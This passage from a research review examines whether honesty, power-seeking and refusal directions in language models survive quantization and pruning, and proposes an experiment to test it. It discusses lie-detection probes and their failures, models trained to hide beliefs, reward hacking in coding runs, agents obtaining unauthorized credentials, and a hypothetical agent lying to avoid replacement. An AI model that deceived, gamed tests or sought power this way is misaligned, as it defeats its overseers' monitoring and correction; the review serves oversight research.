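The steering vectors in the earlier experiments seemed to survive much better, with cosines of at least 0.945 under NF4. The two results are compatible because a difference of means averages out much of the noise, while Duan compared activity token by token. In a token-by-token comparison, independent noise half as large as a feature's normal variation lowers the correlation to 0.89. A feature with a correlation of 0.8 may also still be good enough for a probe, which only has to distinguish texts that contain a concept from those that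 don't.

### Why reconstruction can hide a lost feature

Suppose an activation consists of three perpendicular features and the original autoencoder has one direction for each. If compression rotates a feature out of the dictionary's reach, the old direction captures only the square of the cosine between old and new:

explained variance = Σ (share of variance × cosine²)

| Feature | Share of variance | Cosine if one feature moves | Cosine if all move slightly |
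|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 90% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Topic | 9% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Honesty | 1% | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| **Total explained variance** | | **99%** | **90%** |

Reconstruction is better when only the honesty feature turns, by 84 degrees, than when all three features turn by 18 degrees. But the 84-degree turn makes the old honesty direction nearly useless, while all three features remain readable after turning 18 degrees. In a dictionary with thousands of directions, other features could also compensate for the missing one, so overall reconstruction might not get worse at all.

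The good reconstruction scores after Wanda pruning are therefore consistent with the damage to particular features. Explained variance gives the most weight to whatever varies most, and a concept that matters for safety may account for very little of the variance.

### Rare and frequent features

Borobia and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the original and pruned models to find out which features pruning destroys. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature from the other model's autoencoder were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table compares the 20% of features that are active least often with the 20% that are active most often.

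| Model and pruning | Rarest features surviving | Most frequent features surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 85% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 65% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 76% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 87% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 91% | 23% |

Frequent features may depend on weights with many other uses, while rare features may depend on more specialized weights that pruning is less likely to disrupt.

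But much of this pattern may come from the autoencoders' random starting values, which are set by a number called the seed. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model with different seeds, only 1% to 4% of the features matched, compared with 50% to 80% between an original model and a lightly pruned copy. A pruned copy can't be more similar to the original than the original is to itself, so the similarity of the models can't explain the higher match rate. The comparisons between models seem to have used the same seed on both sides, so many features probably matched because they had started from the same values. This would raise the match rate most for rare features, since training changes a feature's direction mainly when the feature is active.

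Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide a better baseline in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds and found that a feature reappeared in another autoencoder about 75% of the time, using the same cosine cutoff. The features that rarely reappeared were active less often than the stable ones, and removing them barely affected reconstruction. As a group, these unstable features occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, but each autoencoder divided it into different directions. A missing match in a refitted autoencoder therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost information.

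Duan's results don't have the seed problem, because he used one fixed autoencoder. He also found that frequent features were more vulnerable to both quantization and pruning. A feature's peak activity was the strongest single predictor of whether it survived. At six bits, only 5% of the Gemma features in the lowest quarter by peak activity survived, compared with 92% in the highest. This makes sense if compression adds similar amounts of noise to all features, since a strong signal stands out better.

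Pruning and quantization also damaged mostly the same features. Quantizing Gemma to six bits damaged 49% of its active features, and magnitude pruning with a roughly similar effect on perplexity damaged 61%. Of the features damaged by either method, 79% were damaged by both. This is the highest overlap these totals allow, so nearly every feature damaged by quantization must also have been damaged by pruning.

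Borobia and colleagues then tested whether surviving features matter more to the model's output. They switched off one feature at a time, and the effects for features with good and poor matches differed by at most 1.2%. The test may not have been sensitive enough to find a difference, because each time they replaced the activation with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, and the resulting error could easily outweigh the effect of removing a single feature.

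### Matching features with a crosscoder

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features for two models, which avoids having to match two separate dictionaries. It takes both models' activations for the same input and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders on two models that answer questions about images, BLIP-VQA and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They compressed the image encoder and the part that connects it to the language model, using either 50% Wanda pruning or 4-bit integer quantization.

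They compared the two directions u and c of each feature by relative length:

ρ = ‖c‖ / (‖u‖ + ‖c‖)

Here u is the feature's direction in the original model and c is its direction in the compressed model. A value near 0 means the feature exists only in the original model, a value near 1 means it exists only in the compressed model, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both. For shared features, the cosine between u and c measures how far the direction has turned.

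| Model | Compression | Features shared | Average cosine of shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-VQA | Wanda | 98% | 0.10 |
| BLIP-VQA | 4-bit | 64% | 0.69 |
| LLaVA | Wanda | 92% | 0.47 |
| LLaVA | 4-bit | 76% | 0.73 |

Pruning seems to keep nearly all features but rotate them strongly, while quantization keeps fewer features and rotates them less. Elluru and colleagues explain that Wanda protects the most heavily used weights, so the same features remain in use, but removing the other weights changes the features' geometry. Quantization adds a small error to every weight, which leaves strong features nearly in place but can change which minor components matter. The crosscoders still explained at least 70% of the variance in both models, because they have a separate direction for each model and can therefore reconstruct rotated features accurately.

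A cosine of 0.10 is far lower than other evidence suggests. For Gaussian weights, magnitude pruning at this sparsity should give a cosine of about 0.96, and the refusal direction in Llama-3 had a cosine of 0.90 after Wanda pruning when the site stayed the same. The method may therefore have produced much of the apparent rotation.

One problem is that Elluru and colleagues trained each crosscoder on about 470 samples, although each had at least 3,072 features. With so few samples, many different dictionaries could fit the data equally well. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), by contrast, describes training on 100 million pairs of activations.

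Many of the features also never became active, including 75% of those in the smaller BLIP crosscoder after pruning and 24% after quantization. If the two directions of an unused feature start with similar lengths but unrelated random values, the feature will look shared but strongly rotated. If 75% of features had a cosine of 0 and the rest had a cosine of 0.4, the average would be 0.10. It is unclear whether the published averages include unused features.

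The range of ρ that counted as shared also differed between compression methods. For BLIP, it was 0.45 to 0.66 under Wanda but 0.53 to 0.96 under quantization. The quantization range excludes a feature whose direction is equally long in both models but includes one whose direction is 19 times as long in the compressed model. Some features may also be wrongly classed as exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) attributes such errors to a penalty on the length of feature directions, and Elluru and colleagues used a penalty of this kind.

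Even a reliable result would apply only to a narrow part of these models. The crosscoders took as input one summary vector per image from the end of the image encoder, and the questions were about the color or size of objects. The crosscoders did not cover the language model's residual stream, where researchers usually look for directions such as honesty and refusal.

### Refusal in a compressed vision-language model

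For refusal, Elluru and colleagues switched to the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 and used 420 harmful text-and-image inputs. A judge model checked whether each response was a refusal and whether it made sense.

| Compression | Compliance | Compliance among coherent responses | Coherent refusal | Incoherent response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Wanda, 10% | 62% | 62% | 37% | 1% |
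| Wanda, 30% | 64% | 67% | 32% | 4% |
| Wanda, 50% | 56% | 72% | 22% | 22% |
| NF4 | 64% | 65% | 34% | 2% |

The original model refused rarely, partly because 150 of the inputs paired a harmful image with a neutral question, which the model often answered by just describing the image. Pruning half the weights nearly halved the share of coherent refusals, but compliance fell too, because many responses were incoherent. Among coherent responses, compliance rose from 61% to 72% with pruning and to 65% with NF4. NF4 removed about 21 refusals out of 420, so its effect is much smaller and less certain.

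The appendix defines the judge's "incoherent" category as garbled refusals and counts everything else as compliance, so some of the compliant responses may also have been nonsense.

To test whether a few components control refusal, Elluru and colleagues pruned only the 30 that had seemed most important for it. Coherent refusals fell to 32.5%, compared with an average of 32.6% for random sets of the same size. Pruning the other 51 components reduced coherent refusals further, to 27.7%, and made 12.6% of responses incoherent. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on many components.

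The rotated image features can't explain the loss of refusals, because the two experiments used different models and different 4-bit methods. The refusal tests also compressed the language model, but the crosscoder experiments did not.

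## How far the results reach to honesty and power-seeking

Most of the directions measured in compressed models represent properties of the text itself, such as its sentiment, its toxicity or the truth of a plain statement. Honesty also depends on the model's beliefs, and power-seeking depends on its goals. Directions for these concepts are harder to find and check, even at full precision.

### Truth, belief, honesty and deception

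Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids false statements and honest if it asserts what it thinks is true, so an honest model can be wrong. Researchers have to infer what a model thinks. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) takes a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. Strategic deception is an attempt to create a false impression to reach a goal, and it doesn't require a false statement.

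Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's backups. Because of a faulty log, it believes last night's backup failed, although it worked. A manager asks how the backup went.

| Reply | True | Matches the agent's belief | Strategically deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It failed." | No | Yes | No |
| "It worked," to avoid being replaced | Yes | No | Yes |
| "It worked," because the manager asked for the opposite of the agent's view | Yes | No | No |
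| "It started on time," to hide the failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The truth probes tested in compressed models can't separate truth from belief, because the tests used well-known facts that the models mostly believed. The probes also can't separate honesty from deception in the last reply. *AgentDecept* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, whose deception depends on what they observed and the context in which they spoke. It defines separate probe targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation, and the last reply is a case of concealment.

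### What honesty directions track

Zou and colleagues used the same true statements for the honest and dishonest instructions, so their "dishonest" examples contained no lies, and the direction may mostly reflect the role the model was told to play. In *Representation Tuning*, Ackerman (2024) built an honesty vector for a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 by pairing correct answers with an honest persona and wrong answers with a dishonest one, so the vector mixes the truth of the answer with the persona.

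A vector that can make a model lie may do much less to make it honest. Steering toward honesty with Ackerman's vector had little effect on answers to questions about common misconceptions. On 20 morally ambiguous questions, one judge model found the steered reply more honest in 60% of cases and the original in 20%, which could be chance (p = 0.08). Steering toward dishonesty worked better, and the same judge found the original reply more honest in 80% of cases and the steered one in 5%.

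*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on two kinds of lying. In the first, the researchers used system prompts to instruct 31 models to lie about trivia they knew. In the second, they fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. The researchers kept only replies whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief, because a model trained to call the sky green might come to believe it or might just repeat it by reflex.

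Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. For the Apollo probe, a 2025 design trained on facts that follow honest or deceptive instructions, it fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained lies, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. For a new probe, which reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so part of the problem was a badly placed threshold.

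The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the model got its secret about the user's gender from a system prompt instead of from training, the Apollo probe still scored 0.50, so its direction doesn't seem to cover this kind of lie. The other probe scored 0.85 with the system prompt, which suggests that training had weakened or moved the signal it used.

Thresholds also affect published results. The Apollo probe reportedly caught 96% of lies on a role-playing dataset while flagging 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole replies, and correcting this lowered the 96% figure to 73.2%. An experimenter who sets a probe's threshold differently before and after compression could therefore mistake the resulting change in its detection rate for an effect of compression.

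Al Zami and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the same sentence, such as "I do not know the answer", can be a lie or an honest reply depending on what the model knows. Their data came from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies that models wrote themselves. In one part of it, models claim not to know hazardous information that they do know.

The first test used a persona direction, the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. At layer 20 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, this direction usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies (AUROC 0.148). Adding characters who pretend to be ignorant improved the ranking, but mainly because the new direction responded to the wording of denials. Checking whether a reply denied knowledge, without reading any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916.

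Al Zami and colleagues then compared 78 lies with 112 honest denials that used exactly the same words. In Llama and Qwen, the main persona directions did no better than random directions at telling them apart. The researchers built another direction, for knowledge, from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated the lies from the honest denials in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third.

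An "honesty direction" can therefore reflect an instruction, a role, the wording of a denial or the model's knowledge. Even if one of these survives quantization, the others may not. The result also depends on where in the model the direction is measured, as it did for refusal. A standard probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had an AUROC of only 0.12 on these lies at layer 20 of Llama, but a probe trained the same way ranked them well at the middle layer.

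### What power-seeking directions track

Zou and colleagues extracted directions for power in two ways. The first used an existing set of scenarios, ranked by ten kinds of power including economic, political and military power, to find a direction for how much power someone in a described situation has. A story about a general could score high on this direction even if the model has no tendency to seek power. The second used instructions to be power-seeking or power-averse, and it worked better for monitoring the model's own tendencies.

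Zou and colleagues demonstrated the monitoring on a 33-billion-parameter Vicuna model. The power indicator rose when the model's text raised the option of threatening children with a gun to get money. A similar indicator for immorality also rose at the words "use the gun" in a reply that declined to use it. They acknowledge that the indicator may not reliably track intent.

"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" tested control in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that scores players for seeking power and for immoral acts. The table shows averages over 30 games for two Llama-2 chat models.

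| Model | Control | Power | Immorality | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Toward power and immorality | 108.0 | 110.0 | 16.8 |
| 7 billion | None | 106.2 | 100.2 | 19.5 |
| 7 billion | Away from both | 100.0 | 93.5 | 19.4 |
| 13 billion | Toward power and immorality | 105.5 | 97.6 | 17.6 |
| 13 billion | None | 105.4 | 96.6 | 17.7 |
| 13 billion | Away from both | 99.9 | 92.4 | 18.8 |

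Steering the models away from power lowered the power score by 5% to 6% without much effect on the reward. Steering toward power barely changed the larger model's power score. The immorality score moved in the same direction as the power score each time, so the effect may not be specific to power. Zou and colleagues steered the models with trained add-on matrices here, so the scores don't show whether adding a vector would work.

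Newer tests measure power-seeking in different ways. In *Cortex* (2026), a judge model rates a single written reply from 1 to 4 for how strongly it expresses a desire for power. *SysAdmin* (2026) has judge models read an agent's commands and reasoning for signs of self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to its environment and concealment. The judges also see the agent's instructions, because the user may have asked for an action such as installing monitoring software. The judges flagged too many actions, so the researchers used human annotations to correct for this.

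*SafeMCP* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 80 simulated tools, in which an agent might obtain unauthorized credentials and then use them to do harm. Obstacles such as a denied permission force the agent either to fail its task or to gain more power. A vector that makes a model write "I want more influence" does not necessarily change what the model does in these situations.

Braun found steering very uneven across 36 multiple-choice datasets, including one on the inclination to seek power. It is therefore uncertain how well a power-seeking vector works before compression.

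More encouraging evidence comes from a study of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a test without doing the intended task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) covers 103 runs of Qwen3.5-27B on coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The runs had up to 120 turns and around 80,000 tokens each. The vectors for planning a hack and for declining one had a cosine similarity of 0.35, perhaps because both kinds of passage come just before a decision. Subtracting one vector from the other removed the part they shared.

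Meek and colleagues then capped the activations along the resulting direction v:

h′ = h − max(0, h · v − τ) v

The method changes an activation only if its score exceeds the threshold τ. It considerably reduced reward hacking without a comparable loss of ability, and vectors from coding tasks also worked in other settings. A tendency that unfolds over a long run can therefore have a usable direction, although reward hacking is not the same as power-seeking.

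### The argument from tested to untested concepts

The case for expecting honesty and power-seeking directions to survive quantization has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Quantization to four or more bits barely changes the directions tested so far.
2. Models represent honesty and power-seeking in the same way as those concepts.
3. Quantization therefore barely changes the directions for honesty and power-seeking.

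The evidence for the first premise is good. Refitted vectors for sentiment, toxicity and reasoning length had cosine similarities of at least 0.945 with the originals, and Duan's transferred probes lost almost no AUROC. But the premise doesn't cover pruning or behavior. Kadadekar's compressed models kept their refusal directions even when they lost most of their refusals.

The second premise could be weaker. The conclusion would still follow if compression caused similar errors in both classes of examples, whatever form the representation takes. This is plausible for INT8 and NF4, which round weights without using any information about concepts. The honesty direction should therefore rotate about as much as other directions that separate their classes similarly well.

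Even so, few concepts have been tested. Suppose researchers drew eight concepts at random from everything a model represents and found that quantization destroyed none of their directions. If quantization actually destroys a share p of all directions, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)⁸, which stays above 5% until p reaches 31%. The results would therefore be consistent with losing almost a third of all directions. The real sample is also biased, because researchers tend to study concepts whose directions are easy to find.

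The tested concepts may be unusually well separated. Siu and colleagues found that suppressing refusal worked much better than reducing hallucination or bias. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) proposes that a steering vector's reliability depends on how well separated the two sets of activations are. Honesty may be less well separated. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

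The same noise lowers the share of lies caught more for a weak detector than for a strong one. Suppose a detector's scores for lies and for honest replies each have a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages are 2.25 apart. The detector catches 47% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies. If compression adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold moves to keep false alarms at 1%, the detector catches only 38% of lies. If the averages are 5 apart, the same noise lowers the share of lies caught from 99.6% to 98.4%.

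Honesty also depends on context, since a lie detector has to compare a statement with the model's belief. Compression can change the statement or the belief. If compressing a model to two bits per weight loses the information about who invented the telephone, naming the wrong person becomes a mistake instead of a lie. A detector that stopped flagging the answer would be right, but it would be marked wrong if the experimenter reused the original model's labels.

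Small errors can add up over a series of decisions. Suppose a power-seeking plan needs five decisions, each with a probability of 50%. If compression raises each probability to 60%, the chance of completing the plan rises from 3% to 8%, even if the direction hasn't moved. A small error can also change a single decision when the options are nearly tied. In one example from Zou and colleagues, a student had to report a grade of D−, and the model gave the letter D a probability of 39.8% and C a probability of 37.3%. The gap in logits was less than 0.07, so a small rounding error could have made the model lie.

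Compression could also cause more false alarms when monitoring a long run. Meek and colleagues suspected that a brief spike in the score would predict a hack better than the average. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm if any of 80,000 independent token scores passes a threshold, set so that 1% of innocent runs cause an alarm. If compression adds noise half as large as the normal variation in scores, about 15% of innocent runs would cause an alarm. Averaging over the run would remove nearly all of this noise. Real token scores are not independent, so the exact figures would differ, but the maximum is still more sensitive to noise than the average.

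The last objection applies only to methods that use calibration text, such as GPTQ and AWQ. Ordinary web text probably contains few agents with secret instructions, so these methods may do little to protect the relevant contrasts. However, the pruning experiments on refusal and truth gave mixed evidence on how much the choice of text matters.

The argument that concept directions survive compression is strongest for a well-separated honesty direction under INT8, and there is some reason to expect that direction to survive under NF4 too. The argument is weaker for strategic deception and power-seeking, mainly because their directions are less certain even before compression.

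### Mixture-of-experts, reasoning and large models

The published cosines for quantized models come from models with up to 9 billion parameters and conventional layers. Many newer models are mixtures of experts. Each of their expert layers contains many MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts score 2.00 and 1.98, an error of 0.03 can change which one the router chooses. The layer's output then changes by the difference between the two experts' outputs, which can be much larger than an ordinary rounding error. These swaps would mostly cancel in a difference of means if they were equally common in both classes, but they would still add noise to single readings.

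Probes can work in mixture-of-experts models at low precision. Cooney and colleagues tested six that were released in FP8, an eight-bit floating-point format. The Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.86 to 0.95 on prompted lies in these six, compared with a median of 0.84 across all the models in the study. The six were also among the more capable models, where detection generally worked better, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that FP8 helps. Cooney and colleagues trained each probe on the model it monitored, so the results don't show whether a probe trained on a 16-bit version would transfer to the FP8 version.

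FP8 should disturb directions less than NF4. Its grid points are closer together near zero, and its usual version keeps three binary digits after the leading one. For Gaussian weights, this gives an error of 2% to 3%, compared with 9% for NF4 and 0.9% for the 8-bit integer grid.

Reasoning models write long passages before their final answers, and compression can change those passages. If the quantized model's reasoning leads to a different answer, its honesty may change even though the direction is the same. The Apollo probe is applied only to the reply, not to the reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out reasoning models and note that long reasoning may make deception harder to detect.

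Model size may not be an obstacle, since Hollinsworth and colleagues found no loss from 4-bit weights at 70 billion parameters. They also have 4-bit results at 405 billion, but no 16-bit runs above 70 billion to compare them with.

### Models without a full-precision original

Some models have no public full-precision version. OpenAI, for example, released its gpt-oss models with most of their weights in a four-bit format. Software can expand these weights to 16 bits, but this does not recover the detail lost in rounding. If rounding turned −0.33 into −0.30, the expanded weight is still −0.30.

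These models are released with their weights already compressed, so a researcher can extract the direction directly from the compressed weights. The direction would have to survive compression only if someone compressed the released model further. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, Apollo probes trained on the two gpt-oss models reached balanced accuracies of 0.75 and 0.80 on prompted lies.

The same issue arises for a developer who has a vector from an earlier 16-bit checkpoint and then trains the model to work at low precision. The weights then change through both training and rounding. The training may matter more, since LoRA training harmed Duan's transferred probes much more than quantization did.

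### Direct tests after compression

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the closest test of an honesty direction, but it covers only refitted probes. Four-bit quantization changed neither the probes' false-alarm rate nor their AUROC. The lies contradicted or left out facts in the model's instructions, and the researchers did not study deception based on information outside the conversation. In a separate test, probes trained on replies by other authors could wrongly flag more than half of the truthful replies that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote.

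Fu and colleagues trained probes on a 4-bit AWQ model that they had told to lie, but those probes tested whether statements were true. The researchers say they did not cover strategic, goal-driven deception over several turns. Ackerman describes his model as "quantized to half-precision", but this means 16 bits, so his honesty vector does not show that such vectors survive compression.

None of these studies transferred an honesty vector from a full-precision model to a quantized or pruned copy, and none measured a power-seeking direction after compression. Other researchers may have done so, but these results don't show whether either direction survives compression.

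## Experiments that would settle the question

One study could test both whether an honesty vector transfers to a compressed model and how compression affects a power-seeking direction. The design below is a proposal, but many of its parts come from published experiments.

### Four combinations of direction and model

The experimenter extracts one direction from the original model and another from the compressed copy, using the same prompts and the same site in each model. Using each direction in both models gives four conditions.

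| | Used in the original model | Used in the compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Old direction | Baseline | Transferred |
| New direction | Reverse transfer | Refitted |

Makarov ran every cell except reverse transfer for toxicity under NF4. Bhandari and Wade ran the baseline and refitted cells and left transfer to later work. Reverse transfer has little practical use, but it helps explain why a transferred vector fails.

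Steering along v changes a score by roughly g · v, where g is the sensitivity of the later layers. Suppose v and g are both (1, 0) in the original model. Compression might rotate both to (0.6, 0.8), or it might leave v unchanged and weaken g to (0.6, 0).

| Cell | Effect if both turn | Effect if only g weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Transferred | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refitted | 1 | 0.6 |
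| Reverse transfer | 0.6 | 1 |

A vector transferred from the original model to the compressed one loses 40% of its effect whether compression has turned the direction or changed only the later layers. Refitting the vector on the compressed model helps only if the direction has turned. If only the later layers have changed, the refitted vector still works when transferred back to the original model, which confirms that it is sound.

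The next table lists every possible pattern, provided that the old direction works in the original model.

| Transferred | Refitted | Reverse transfer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The direction survives, and either vector can replace the other |
| Fails | Works | Fails | The direction has rotated, and refitting repairs it |
| Fails | Works | Works | The old direction relied on a signal that compression removed, and the new one uses what is left |
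| Fails | Fails | Works | The new direction is sound, but the compressed model's activations are too noisy or its later layers respond too weakly |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Extraction from the compressed model fails, so the old vector is the better choice |
| Works | Works | Fails | The compressed model responds to both directions, but the original does not respond to the new one |
| Works | Fails | Works | The new vector has a side effect that only the compressed model is sensitive to, or the result is noise |
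| Fails | Fails | Fails | The concept is lost at this site or has moved to another |

Reading and steering can give different patterns, since a probe still works in all four cells if only g weakens.

The experimenter should report the cosine between the two directions but not use it to decide whether a direction survived, because very similar vectors can steer differently. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) identified the directions in which small changes to a steering vector affect behavior most sharply. These directions accounted for only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so removing them left a vector whose cosine with the original was above 0.974. Steering along the sharp directions alone pushed behavior the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs.

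### Concepts and models

The study would use honesty and power-seeking as the main concepts, with refusal and sentiment as checks because they already have published results. If the software can't reproduce those results at full precision, its results for honesty mean little.

| Concept | Contrast for extraction | Steering test |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Honest and dishonest instructions, and separately the model's own honest replies and lies | Share of honest answers under pressure to lie |
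| Power-seeking | Instructions to seek influence and instructions without that aim | Share of answers that decline unneeded resources or influence |
| Refusal | Harmful and harmless requests | Share of requests refused |
| Sentiment | Positive and negative text | Classifier score of the generated text |

*What Can We Actually Steer?* gives some reason to expect usable baselines. It found that deception and power-seeking were among the most steerable behaviors it tested. Ten examples were enough to find a direction, but using 100 or more made the direction less noisy and allowed stronger steering before the text became incoherent.

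*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) provides an honesty test that separates lying from being wrong. It elicits the model's belief, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that MASK has more than 1,500 examples in six categories, such as known facts, invented statistics and doubling down on an earlier falsehood. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three steering methods raised the share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3.

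Compression can change a model's beliefs, so the experimenter has to elicit them again from each compressed model. The main comparison should use only questions on which the original and compressed models hold the same belief.

For power-seeking, the study could start from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), which pairs two system prompts with 30 everyday questions, such as what makes a good leader. One prompt tells the model to maximize its influence and control, and the other tells it to be "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight". The resulting direction may therefore mix power-seeking with a lack of deference. A second version should replace the deferential prompt with one for an ordinary assistant that has no interest in influence. The proposed study would also use 400 questions, because 30 are too few. If the random part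 of each difference is twice as long as the shared part, directions from two separate sets of 30 would have a cosine of only about 0.88.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) provides a suitable behavioral test. It has 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would decline resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task requires. The proposed study would use Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B because Kaplan used the test on both, so its precision on them is known. Without steering, Llama gave the acceptable answer about 63% of the time, while Qwen gave it about 95% of the time when it reasoned first. Steering Qwen away from seeking power could hardly raise that figure, so the study has to steer toward seeking power as well.

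A judge model could also rate longer answers. The scale in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) runs from 0, for rejecting power, to 10, for a strong inclination to seek or accept it. A good motive does not lower the score, so an answer can score high for accepting a position of authority in order to help people.

The study should test Qwen with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan trained the model on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to the self-interest questions were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often than that copy, and its activations had also moved. Reasoning might hide a change caused by compression in the same way.

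### Compression levels and fixed sites

Each model would have 19 compressed versions.

| Method | Levels | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 8 bits | 1 |
| NF4 | 4 bits | 1 |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 4 and 3 bits | 4 |
| AQLM | 2 bits | 1 |
| Magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT | 20%, 35%, 50% and 65% sparsity | 12 |

The experimenter can store the rounded or pruned weights as ordinary 16-bit numbers for every method except LLM.int8(), which also rounds a layer's inputs and needs its own software. All the other versions can then run in the same software, so the experimenter won't mistake differences between programs for effects of compression.

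The experimenter chooses the layer and token position once, using the original model and a separate set of validation prompts, and keeps them for every compressed version. This avoids the refusal study's confusion between sites and directions. Siu and colleagues have published code that can make this choice. It tries every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth at several steering strengths, then rejects any setting that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. The experimenter should search other sites in a compressed model only if all three remaining cells fail.

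All vectors should have the same length, and every cell should use the strength chosen on the original model. A user who transfers a vector without retuning it would do the same. To compare losses of ability, the experimenter would instead use the matched-effect method, with math problems as the test. Siu and colleagues also measure side effects on other behaviors with

side effects = √(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

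Squaring prevents opposite changes from canceling. If steering changes three other scores by +4, −4 and 0 points, the average change is zero, but the root-mean-square change is 3.3 points.

### Held-out tests and fixed thresholds

For each concept, the study needs five separate sets of 400 prompt pairs for extraction, another 400 pairs for validation, and 1,000 test items. The test items should cover topics that appear in none of the other sets, since a probe may otherwise detect the topic instead of the concept.

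The experimenter sets the transferred probe's threshold on the original model's validation scores and applies it unchanged to the compressed model. Choosing the best threshold afterward would hide a shift in the scores. Aiersilan, for example, kept the probes' threshold at 0.5 but gave most of the competing methods the threshold that maximized their share of correct detections minus their share of false alarms. The proposed study would report three results for each compressed model:

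- the transferred probe at its old threshold
- the transferred probe at a new threshold, set on the compressed model's validation scores
- a refitted probe

If all three results are poor, the concept may be unreadable, or the probe may generalize poorly to the test topics. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes an upper-bound probe that can help separate these explanations. The probe trains on half of a test dataset and scores the other half. If it works where the ordinary refitted probe fails, the model still contains the information.

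The first test should run the original and compressed models on the same replies, and the second should run each model on its own. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend training a detector on the model's own text if it will be used on such text, so the second test needs probes trained on the models' own replies.

### Controls

The five extraction sets give five directions from the original model. The ten pairwise comparisons of these directions measure re-extraction noise, which is the baseline for any change after compression. The experimenter should also steer the original model with directions from two of the sets.

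Vectors extracted from examples with shuffled labels, which Nguyen and colleagues used, are a better comparison than completely random vectors. Testing twenty of them per model would show how much steering results from adding any vector of the same length as the concept vector.

*Random weight noise.* Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations*, replaced the rounding error in each group of 64 weights with random noise of the same typical size. This control tests whether the pattern of rounding errors matters or only their size. It needs several draws because the results vary between them. In a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model, they measured a preference for certain answer letters, on a scale from 0 to 0.75, of 0.53 after 4-bit rounding, but 0.15 and 0.37 with two draws of noise. The proposed study would use three draws at each of three noise sizes, matching 4-bit rounding, 3-bit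 rounding and 50% magnitude pruning.

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that 8-bit image classifiers could keep their accuracy while changing 2.4% to 4.1% of their decisions. Two 8-bit versions made with different calibration samples disagreed about as often. The proposed study would therefore repeat 4-bit GPTQ and 50% Wanda with new calibration text. It would also make 4-bit and 3-bit GPTQ versions whose calibration text includes examples of honesty, lying and power-seeking. If these versions preserve the directions better, the concepts' absence from the usual calibration text was part of the problem.

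*Matched size and matched ability.* A pruned model has to record which weights are missing, which takes about one bit per weight. With 16-bit weights and a sparsity of s, it needs

bits per weight = 16(1 − s) + 1

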